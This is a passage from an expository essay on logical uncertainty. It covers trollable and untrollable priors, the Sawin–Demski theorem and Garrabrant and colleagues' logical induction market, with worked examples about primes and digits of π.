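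| Gaifman, 2004 | The laws apply only inside a finite set | Incoherence inside the set | Grows quickly with the set |
| Christiano, 2014 | Weaker constraints replace full logical consistency | Breaches of the weaker constraints | Tractable by design |
| Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2012 | Incoherence becomes a matter of degree | Nothing outright, but less incoherence is better | An exact rate requires the true answers |

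Even the rule that a proved statement gets credence 1 is open to doubt. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, imagines that he has proved a theorem and checked the proof several times. A colleague then tells him that a friend has been slipping people a drug that causes unnoticed reasoning errors in 99% of those who take it. Staying certain would be unreasonable even if he is immune and the proof is correct. Ordinary fallibility has the same effect to a lesser degree, and Christensen would not bet his house against a nickel on any proof of his own. A limited reasoner should therefore treat "this proof is correct" as another uncertain statement in the group.

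### Constraints do not supply frequencies

A reasoner that spreads its credence evenly over the remaining combinations cannot learn from how similar statements turned out. Suppose it has settled 1,000 of them and found 900 true. If it has proved nothing that links them to the next one, the next one is true in half of the remaining combinations, so the reasoner's credence in it is still 1/2. The reasoner in MIRI's example would assign it 90%.

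One reply is that a frequency can further constrain the credences. Among 100 consecutive numbers near the trillionth prime, where the density of primes is about 1/31, the credences that each number is prime should add up to about 3.2. Logic rules out the even numbers and the multiples of 5, which leaves 40 candidates, and an equal split gives each about 8.1%. The two kinds of decomposition fit together well here, but the 3.2 came from the prime number theorem and could not have been derived by applying logic to "this number is either prime or not".

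### Misleading a reasoner with true theorems

The robot's credence in the right answer fell to 1/512 because the nine exclusions came in an unlucky order. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that an adversary can cause far worse errors. The argument concerns a reasoner that has credences for all the statements of arithmetic and updates by Bayes' theorem on whatever someone proves to it. A program can compute these credences, which obey propositional logic and never give a theorem credence 0. The simplest version of the argument is mostly Garrabrant's.

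1. Let x be any statement that the reasoner is unsure of. Some theorem t must have a credence of at most 1/2 given x. Otherwise every theorem would be above 1/2 and every refutable statement below it, and a program could use these credences to tell theorems from refutable statements. Logicians have proved that no program can do that.
2. Since t is a theorem, "if x, then t" is a theorem too. The adversary proves this conditional but doesn't prove t.
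3. The conditional is automatically true wherever x is false, so the reasoner rules out nothing there. Where x is true, it keeps only the part in which t is also true, which is at most half. The odds on x therefore fall by at least half.
4. The adversary finds another such theorem and does the same again.

If x is "the trillionth prime ends in 3" and the reasoner starts with 25% credence in x, ten theorems reduce that credence to at most 0.03%, although x is true. To raise the credence, the adversary finds a refutable statement c that the reasoner thinks likely if x is false, and proves "if c, then x". Starting from 0.03%, twenty theorems of this kind bring the credence to at least 99.7%. The adversary can keep lowering and raising the credence this way until someone settles x, or forever if the axioms leave x undecided.

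Mathematicians can have a similar reaction. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size. Learning this may reasonably make someone doubt the axiom. The adversary exploits the same reaction by showing that x implies statements the reasoner doubts only because it hasn't seen their proofs. Proving such a statement t would reverse the loss of confidence in x, since anyone who knows t learns nothing from "if x, then t". The adversary succeeds by always proving the conditional first.

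Few people face an adversary who selects theorems to confuse them. Demski mainly worries that reasoners may mislead themselves, because they choose which theorems to prove next and could follow a bad order by accident. Someone at MIRI suggested that the reasoner should allow for how the theorems were selected, as one would if a person were choosing which coloured balls from a pit to show. Demski's *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* argues that this is harder than it sounds. A weaker adversary can succeed with theorems that each cut the odds by less than half. If each theorem cuts the odds by only 1%, 69 of them halve the odds.

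Giving up Bayes' theorem for proofs would avoid the problem, but Demski had an argument for keeping it. A reasoner who plans what to do if x turns out to be provable should later follow that plan, and for ordinary evidence this leads to Bayesian updating. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he came to doubt the specific conditions he had used to extend this argument to proofs, partly because of the trolling theorem.

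### A prior that resists

*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents Sam Eisenstat's method for keeping Bayesian updating while stopping the swings in probability. The method starts with a probability distribution that gives every sentence some chance of being drawn.

1. Draw sentences one after another, rejecting any that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic alone.
2. Treat the resulting list as the order in which nature announces truths. The credence in a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere in the list.
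3. When someone proves a theorem, update on "the next announcement was this theorem", which contains more information than the theorem itself.

The third step adds a model of where the theorems come from, as the suggestion about the ball pit required. If the announcements so far haven't settled x, then x could still be the next sentence drawn, so its credence never falls below its chance in the lottery. "Not x" could also be drawn, so the credence of x never rises above 1 minus the chance of drawing "not x". If each of these chances is 1 in 1,000, the credence of x stays between 0.1% and 99.9% until proofs settle x, whatever the adversary does.

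The credences also converge to limits that depend on which theorems are eventually proved, not on the order of the proofs. If every provable sentence is eventually proved, the limit is fully coherent. A program can compute the credences at any stage to any desired accuracy.

A comment under *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out a weakness that matters for sequences. The chances in the lottery cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 1% or more. Since "n is prime" has infinitely many instances, the guaranteed range for all but finitely many of them is almost the whole interval from 0 to 1. The guarantee would give very little protection to someone betting on the instances of a long-run law.

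Eisenstat's reasoner also has to obey propositional logic in full. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* proposes drawing at random from programs that accept or reject lists of sentences within a time limit, and dropping any that reject what has already been proved. Propositional consistency would then be one pattern among many that the reasoner could learn. A difficulty soon emerged, because a rule can reach a point where it rejects both a sentence and its negation. The proposal left open how to believe that such a rule will continue to hold.

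### Beliefs about general statements

Long-run laws are general statements, which logicians classify by how their "for every" and "there is" alternate.

- A Π₁ statement claims that every n passes some test that a computation can carry out. Goldbach's conjecture is one.
- A Π₂ statement claims that for every n there is an m such that the two pass a test. The twin prime conjecture is one, because it claims that beyond every n there is a pair of twin primes.
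- A Π₃ statement adds another layer. "The share of 7s in π tends to a tenth" means that for every margin there is a point after which every share lies within the margin of a tenth.

It seems reasonable to hope that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true Π₁ statement will become certain of it in the limit. In 2013, the mathematician Will Sawin and Demski proved that, under some plausible coherence conditions, such a reasoner must give arbitrarily low limiting credences to some true Π₂ statements. MIRI's *New report* (2014) describes their work.

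1. Suppose an assignment is coherent and gives every true Π₁ statement credence 1. Suppose also that it is *computably approximable*, which *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* defines as meaning that each credence is the limit of numbers that a program outputs.
2. If a Π₂ statement is false, there is some n for which no m works. "No m works for this n" is then a true Π₁ statement, so it has credence 1. It contradicts the Π₂ statement, which must have credence 0.
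3. Now suppose that every true Π₂ statement had a credence of at least 0.01. The program's outputs would eventually stay above 0.005 for each true one and below it for each false one.
4. Anyone watching the outputs could then guess whether a Π₂ statement was true, and would change their mind only finitely many times before settling on the right answer. Logicians have proved that no program can achieve this for all Π₂ statements.
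5. So some true Π₂ statement has a credence below 0.01. The same argument works for any other positive number.

The theorem can be turned into one about frequencies. Given a true Π₂ statement with a credence below 0.01, a program can write a sequence that normally alternates between yes and no while it searches for an m that works for n = 1, then for n = 2, and so on. Each time it finds one, it writes a run of yeses as long as the whole sequence so far, which raises the share of yeses to about three quarters or more. If the Π₂ statement were false, the runs would eventually stop and the share would tend to one half. Because the assignment is coherent, it must therefore give a credence above 0.99 to the claim that the share tends to one half. But the Π₂ statement is true, so the runs never stop and the share doesn't tend to one half.

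An assignment of this kind can therefore be almost certain of a false long-run law, even though a computation settles every term of the sequence. This can't happen with the prime number theorem, because it has a proof. Sawin and Demski's result concerns laws that nobody can prove or disprove from the axioms, and it doesn't identify which laws the assignment gets wrong. A reasoner can avoid the result by keeping some doubt about unproved "always" claims, however many instances agree with them.

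Stating how fast a share approaches its limit can also simplify the logical form of a law. It removes the clause "there is a point after which" and can turn a Π₃ statement into a Π₁ statement. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that the Riemann hypothesis implies that π(x) differs from li(x) by less than (√x ln x)/(8π) for every x ≥ 2,657. The bound also implies the hypothesis, which is therefore equivalent to a Π₁ statement, although it is much stronger than the prime number theorem.

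## Learning frequencies before the proofs arrive

In 2016 MIRI's researchers had one method for keeping related credences consistent and another for learning from frequencies. For consistency, they defined *inductive coherence*, which makes three demands on credences that a reasoner revises day by day:

- The credence in a plain contradiction tends to 0.
- If a fast program lists statements that each provably imply the next, the credence in the nth statement on day n converges.
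- If a fast program lists groups of three statements, and in each group exactly one is provably true, the three credences in group n on day n tend to a total of 1.

The reasoner must meet these demands even when it has not found the proofs. For frequencies, a second paper treated predicting long computations as a learning problem in which answers can arrive after any delay. It judged forecasters only on widely spaced predictions. MIRI reported that neither method seemed to help with the other's problem and that the two were hard to reconcile. Later that year, Garrabrant and colleagues got both properties from one requirement, that no fast betting strategy can make unlimited money from the reasoner's credences at limited risk.

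### A market in mathematical statements

The *logical induction criterion* treats credences as prices. On each day n, every sentence of arithmetic has a price between 0 and 1, and a share in it pays $1 if the sentence is true. The definition has three other parts.

- **A source of theorems.** This is a program that announces a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws one. The standard example announces, on day n, every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. It is slow, because the shortest proof about a remote digit of π may be astronomically long.
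- **Traders.** A trader is a program that issues orders to buy and sell shares at the day's prices. The orders may depend on all the prices so far, but they must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price changes an order only slightly. A trader is *efficiently computable* if its number of steps on day n is at most some fixed power of n. With an allowance of n², it has 10,000 steps on day 100 and a trillion on day one million.
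- **Plausible worlds.** A trader's shares need a value before anyone knows which sentences are true. A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if the labels obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and every sentence announced so far is true in it.

A trader *exploits* the market if the total value of its cash and shares, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

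Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the source announces the theorem on day 10. The trader's worst possible valuation is a loss of $4.50 on day 9, when a world in which all nine shares are worthless is still plausible. From day 10 on, each purchase immediately earns 50 cents, so the trader exploits the market.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B alone. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the source outputs "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

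### Prices that no trader can exploit

Continuity matters because some sentences are about the market itself. For example, the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" is true and worth $1 at any price below 50 cents, and false and worth nothing at 50 cents or more. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must make no trade at some price in between.

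The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues uses this fact to set each day's prices.

1. *Find prices for one trader.* Start from any list of prices for the sentences the trader deals in. Raise each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, and cut the result off at 0 and 1. This operation is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain in any world. A program can search for prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, which makes less than $1 over all days together.
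2. *Limit the losses.* A program can list all the efficiently computable traders. For each trader and each whole number b, make a copy that shrinks its orders so that it never loses more than b dollars in any plausible world.
3. *Merge the copies.* Combine them all into one large trader, in which the copy of trader k with budget b trades at 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ of its normal size. Added up, the scaled budgets come to $2.
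4. *Set each day's prices against the large trader*, as in step 1.

If some trader exploited these prices, one of its copies would too. That copy's scaled-down gains would still grow without limit, while all the other copies together could lose at most $2. The large trader would then gain without limit. But step 1 keeps its gains below $1, so no trader can exploit these prices.

The same arithmetic shows that the protection is loose, since trader k with budget b can gain up to 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For the hundredth trader on the list and a budget of $1, that is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. The list has to include every fast program, so if it is ordered from shortest to longest, a 100-bit program may come near place 2¹⁰⁰. Every trader's winnings eventually stop growing, but prices can be badly wrong for an immense time before then.

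### Patterns of theorems

The simplest result about logical inductors is *provability induction*. Pₙ(φₙ) is the price on day n of φₙ, the nth statement in a sequence. If a fast program lists the statements, then Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 when all of them are theorems, and Pₙ(φₙ) → 0 when all of them are refutable. This holds even if the nth statement is proved or refuted long after day n.

For example, suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. The statement "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, and running the program would eventually prove it. If the statement's price on day n were below 95 cents for infinitely many n, a trader could buy one share, wait until the source announced that statement, collect $1 and start again. The trader would gain at least 5 cents each time and never have more than $1 at risk. Garrabrant and colleagues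 compare this to how G. H. Hardy could reasonably start to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

Traders enforce relations between statements in the same way. If the prices of the ten claims about a remote digit of π add up to $1.05, a trader can sell one share of each for a sure gain of 5 cents. So for any sequence of such groups that a fast program can list, the prices in group n on day n tend to a total of 1. The same holds for more complicated linear relations. If a fast program can list groups of seven statements, and exactly three in each group are true, the seven prices tend to a total of 3, even if nobody can tell which three. The prices come to satisfy these relations before anyone has noticed or proved them, whereas most proposals for weakened coherence enforced a relation only afterward.

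*Preemptive learning* concerns prices that will change later. In symbols,

lim inf Pₙ(φₙ) = lim inf (the highest price of φₙ on day n or later),

where "lim inf" is the lowest level to which a sequence keeps returning as n grows. Suppose every statement will at some later time reach a price of at least 10 cents. Then the price on day n cannot keep falling below 10 cents by a fixed margin, because a trader could buy at the low price and sell when it rose. A mirror-image result covers prices that will later fall. Together they imply that if each statement is going to spend some time at 10 cents before its answer arrives, its price on day n already tends to 10 cents. Whether the market ever settles on 10 cents is a question about frequencies, which this theorem doesn't answer.

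### Digits of π at Ackermann positions

The Ackermann function Ack(m, n) grows so fast that Ack(1,1), Ack(2,2) and Ack(3,3) are 3, 7 and 61, while Ack(4,4) is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3. Let φₙ be the statement "the decimal digit of π at position Ack(n,n) is a 7". The first three of these digits are 1, 6 and 5. Any known way of computing the later ones would take far more steps than a trader has on day n.

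Garrabrant and colleagues define what it means for such a sequence to look random to the traders. A *weighting* gives each statement φᵢ a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. A fast program has to be able to work out each weight, and the weight may depend continuously on the prices up to day i. If all the weights are 0 or 1, the weighting simply picks out an endless subsequence. Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. The sequence is *pseudorandom with frequency p* relative to the market if, for every such weighting,

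(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) → p.

The theorem is that Pₙ(φₙ) then tends to p. So if 7s appear pseudorandomly among the digits with frequency 10%, the price of "it is a 7" must tend to 10 cents. To see why, suppose the price is below 8 cents infinitely often.

1. A trader buys shares in φₙ on day n whenever the price is below 9 cents. It places a full order below 8 cents, and the order shrinks steadily to nothing between 8 and 9 cents, which keeps it continuous.
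2. A full order is one share, minus whatever the trader still holds in statements whose answers it has not seen. It therefore never has more than one undecided share. It looks for answers by running the source of theorems for as long as its time limit allows, so it may notice them late.
3. Its purchases add up to infinity. Suppose instead that all purchases after some day came to less than half a share. Once the answers to the older statements were in, the trader would have room for more than half a share, and the next price below 8 cents would make it buy that much.
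4. The daily purchases are therefore a weighting of the kind in the definition. By pseudorandomness, a tenth of the shares pay out in the long run, so at some point the average payout rises above 9.5 cents a share and stays there.
5. Each share cost at most 9 cents. After buying S shares, the trader is ahead by at least S/2 cents minus $1 in every plausible world, where the $1 allows for the undecided shares. This grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

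A logical inductor rules this out, so its price can be below 8 cents only finitely often. The same argument works for any other margin. For prices that are too high, the argument uses a trader that sells.

The trader needs no insight into π and makes money only from the gap between the price and the frequency. Everything else depends on the unproven assumption that the digits are pseudorandom, which would imply, among other things, that a tenth of the digits at these positions are 7s. A sequence of genuine tosses of a biased coin would satisfy the definition of pseudorandomness with probability 1.

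Unlike the irreducible patterns of the Benford test, this notion of pseudorandomness sets no speed at which the frequency has to approach p, so a sequence can qualify even if its bias fades very slowly. It also depends on the market's prices. The 2015 definition could require an algorithm to answer p even when it had enough time to compute the truth. In a market whose prices were high for true statements and low for false ones, a trader could give weight only to statements with high prices. The fraction of those statements that are true would differ from p, so the sequence would not be pseudorandom relative to that market, and the theorem would not require a price of p.

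### When good credences look badly calibrated

Logical inductors are calibrated in a limited sense called *recurring unbiasedness*. For any sequence of decidable statements that a fast program can list, and any weighting of the kind defined above, the weighted average of price minus truth, Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ, gets arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If this average has a limit, the limit is 0. So if the price is near 80 cents infinitely often, and the share of true statements among those priced near 80 cents has a limit, that limit is 80%.

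"Infinitely often" is a weaker guarantee than "in the long run", and Garrabrant and colleagues use a sequence called *clusters* to show why they could not prove the stronger one. Its statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every statement in block k is the same claim, that the decimal digit of π at position Ack(k,k) is even.

| Block | Statements | Decimal of π | Truth of the block | Share true so far |
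|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | False | 0% |
| 2 | 2 to 11 | 6 | True | 90.9% |
| 3 | 12 to 111 | 5 | False | 9.0% |
| 4 | 112 to 1,111 | Unknown | Unknown | 0.9% or 90.9% |

Each block is about nine times as long as all the earlier blocks together. At the end of a true block, more than 90% of the statements so far are true, and at the end of a false one, fewer than 10% are. If both kinds of block keep turning up, the share of true statements never settles. Someone who cannot predict the digits should still give each statement a 50% probability. By the end of the tenth block, they will have given 50% to a billion consecutive statements that were either all true or all false. They made no mistake, because a single digit determines whether all billion are true.

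The definition of pseudorandomness fails here, since even weighting every statement equally gives no limiting frequency. A stronger version of the theorem therefore considers only *patient* weightings, which place a limited total weight on the statements between day n and some later day f(n). With f(n) = 10n, a patient weighting's total weight on each block is limited, however long the block is. If the parities of the digits are unpredictable, the limiting frequency is one half under every patient weighting, and the prices tend to 50 cents.

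A trader with a limited budget is naturally patient because it cannot keep placing bets of the same size on a billion statements while waiting for one answer. The paper on delayed feedback dealt with the same difficulty by spacing out the predictions it judged. It found that even an optimal forecaster may keep doing worse on average, by a lasting amount, than some rival does in hindsight. In the clusters sequence, for example, at the end of every true block, a forecaster who had said 90% throughout would look much better than one who had said 50%.

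The guarantee is stronger when answers arrive promptly. If a fast program can work out how the earlier statements in a subsequence turned out before the next prediction is due, the average bias on that subsequence tends to 0, rather than only coming arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often.

### What a logical inductor believes about primes

A logical inductor learns to price "n is prime" on day n according to whether n is actually prime, rather than at the density of primes near n, which is about 1/ln n. It can do this because testing n by division up to √n takes fewer than n divisions, which is well within a trader's limits. For each n, let φₙ be whichever of "n is prime" and "n is not prime" is true. A fast program can list these theorems, so by provability induction their prices tend to 1. If the market priced "n is prime" at 7 cents for every n near a million, a trader could profit by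 buying it for the primes and selling it for the composites.

The polynomial-time test for primality can handle a number with n digits, or n³ digits, on day n, so primality is out of reach only for numbers with more digits than any fixed power of n. Let Nₙ be the whole number formed by the first 2ⁿ digits of π, starting 31, 3,141 and 31,415,926. The statement "Nₙ is prime" is short, but no known method finds even the last digit of Nₙ within a trader's time limit. The natural credence is 1/ln Nₙ, or about 1 in 2.3 × 2ⁿ. A version of the theorem allows the frequency to change with n, but it guarantees only that the difference between the price and 1/ln Nₙ tends to 0. Since 1/ln Nₙ also tends to 0, a price of 0 or a price a thousand times too high would satisfy this guarantee.

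The criterion behind the theorem even conflicts with the natural credence in this case. At prices of exactly 1/ln Nₙ, a trader could buy one share every day and spend only about 53 cents in total, because the prices shrink quickly. If the answers take much longer than n days to arrive, the number of undecided shares keeps growing. Unless the source of theorems has produced one that links the statements, there is a plausible world in which all the undecided ones are true, and in that world the trader's gains have no upper limit. To avoid exploitation, the market has to price infinitely many of these statements far above 1/ln Nₙ, although probably almost none of them are true.

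Statements about enormous numbers can also be predictable. For example, the first three cases of "Ack(n,n) is prime" are true, with values 3, 7 and 61. From n = 4 onwards, Ack(n,n) is 3 less than a power tower of at least four 2s. Every such tower leaves remainder 3 on division by 13, so Ack(n,n) is a multiple of 13. A fast program can therefore list the theorems "Ack(n,n) is not prime" for n ≥ 4, and the price of "Ack(n,n) is prime" tends to 0.

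A suitable test needs statements that traders cannot settle in time and that are true with a frequency that stays away from 0. One candidate is "the number of primes below Ack(n,n) is even". In 2012 Terence Tao, Ernest Croot and Harald Helfgott published a method for finding the parity of the number of primes up to x in slightly fewer than √x steps, but for x = Ack(n,n) that is still far more than any power of n. If the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency one half, the price tends to 50 cents. Nobody has proved anything about this assumption, and the known cases don't help. There are 1, 3 and 17 primes below 3, 7 and 61, so the first three statements are all false, but three fair coins would also all land tails one time in eight.

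A credence of 50% about parity does not involve the density of the primes. To bring the density in, take the same numbers Nₙ and the statement "there is a prime between Nₙ and Nₙ + ln Nₙ". If each number in that interval is prime with probability 1/ln Nₙ, independently of the others, the chance that none of them is prime is

(1 − 1/ln Nₙ) to the power ln Nₙ, which tends to 1/e, or about 36.8%.

The price therefore tends to 63.2 cents if the sequence is pseudorandom with the corresponding frequency. In 1976 Patrick Gallagher showed that a uniform version of the k-tuples conjecture implies a share of 63.2% for intervals starting at random places. If primes were only half as common, the share would be 39.3%. Correct prices for these statements therefore in effect reflect the density 1/ln N, whatever the market price of the prime number theorem.

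### Speed, single statements and laws

All these results concern limits, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable bound on the waiting time exists. Suppose a program could name, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the price would be within that margin of 1 if the sentence were a theorem. One could then test whether a given sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof, and the second looks for a margin and a day later than the one named for it on which the price is below 1 by more than that margin. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If it is not, its price tends to something below 1, for a reason explained later, so the second search succeeds. Together the searches would decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, which no program can do.

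The criterion also doesn't guarantee that any single price is accurate. A logical inductor would still satisfy it if all the prices on day 23 were replaced with 0, because a trader can make only a limited amount from finitely many bad days. The guarantee may therefore help little in practice. With the Ackermann digits, for example, only three claims that "the digit is a 7" would be settled for as long as anyone could run such a market, and all three are false.

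The axioms may leave a general law open even when they settle each of its instances. Every sentence's price still converges, since otherwise a trader could keep buying it low and selling it high, and the limiting prices form a coherent assignment. If the axioms leave a sentence open, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. The price cannot tend to 0, because a trader with $1 could then buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, and so on, halving the threshold each time. The trader would collect endlessly many shares for at most $1, and because the axioms never refute the sentence, there would always be a plausible world in which every share was worth $1. A similar argument, with a trader that sells shares, shows that the price cannot tend to 1.

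If Goldbach's conjecture is true but not provable, a logical inductor's price for it will stay below 1 forever, while its price for each instance tends to 1. The same applies to the claim that 7s make up a tenth of the digits of π. The prime number theorem has a proof, so its price tends to 1, but the logical induction criterion permits any price on any finite number of days. So a logical inductor can price instances at their frequency while its price for the law is still low.

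Garrabrant and colleagues gave up certainty about true "always" claims to make the prices computable. Sawin and Demski's theorem had already shown that no computable method can combine coherence in the limit with good beliefs about every true law. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies the same conflict as a problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam had wanted a theory of inductive reasoning with a language rich enough for science and probabilities that people could use. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir built one on arithmetic. Its probabilities satisfy *Gaifman's condition*, which says that the probability of "every n has the property" is the limit of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. A reasoner who meets this condition becomes certain of a law as its instances come in.

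Mercier and colleagues explain that Gaifman and Snir's framework gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and every falsehood 0, so a formula defining the probabilities would also define arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, so the probabilities cannot be defined in arithmetic, let alone computed. Mercier and colleagues then base the probabilities on provability instead of truth, which makes them definable but still not computable.

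A formula can also define the limiting prices of a logical inductor, as the limits of a program's outputs. But no program can compute them to any desired accuracy, because such a program could separate the theorems from the refutable statements, which is impossible. The limiting prices also break Gaifman's condition. If an "always" claim is true but unprovable, the first n instances together have a limiting price of 1 for every n, but the claim itself has a lower limiting price.

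### From prices to decisions

A logical inductor assigns a price to every statement but has no way of deciding which question to work on next. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using these prices in games between programs that read each other's code before playing. One such program, FairBot, bases its move on whether it can find a proof of a required statement, such as "the opponent will cooperate", within a fixed search limit. It treats a statement it narrowly failed to prove like one with no evidence for it. A logical inductor's prices would instead give a player with limited computing power a degree of confidence in the opponent's cooperation while it continues to search for proofs.

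Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer made the decisions themselves the subject of *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of choices, and after each one it learns the reward only for the option it took. It also states in advance how much it expects to receive. Fast programs act as hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

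- In the long run, its stated expectations do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent keeps testing it, and may go on ignoring its advice only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises.

Suppose that in each round n the agent can take either 5 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if the decimal of π at position Ack(n,n) is a 7. One hypothesis always recommends the ticket and predicts a reward of slightly less than 10 cents. If the digits are pseudorandom and 7 appears with frequency 10%, this prediction holds in the long run, however the agent spaces its tests. The agent therefore cannot keep expecting less than the hypothesis predicts. Since its expectations may not exceed its rewards, it has to take the ticket in nearly every round. It thus acts as if it had a credence of 10%, though it doesn't have to state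 one.
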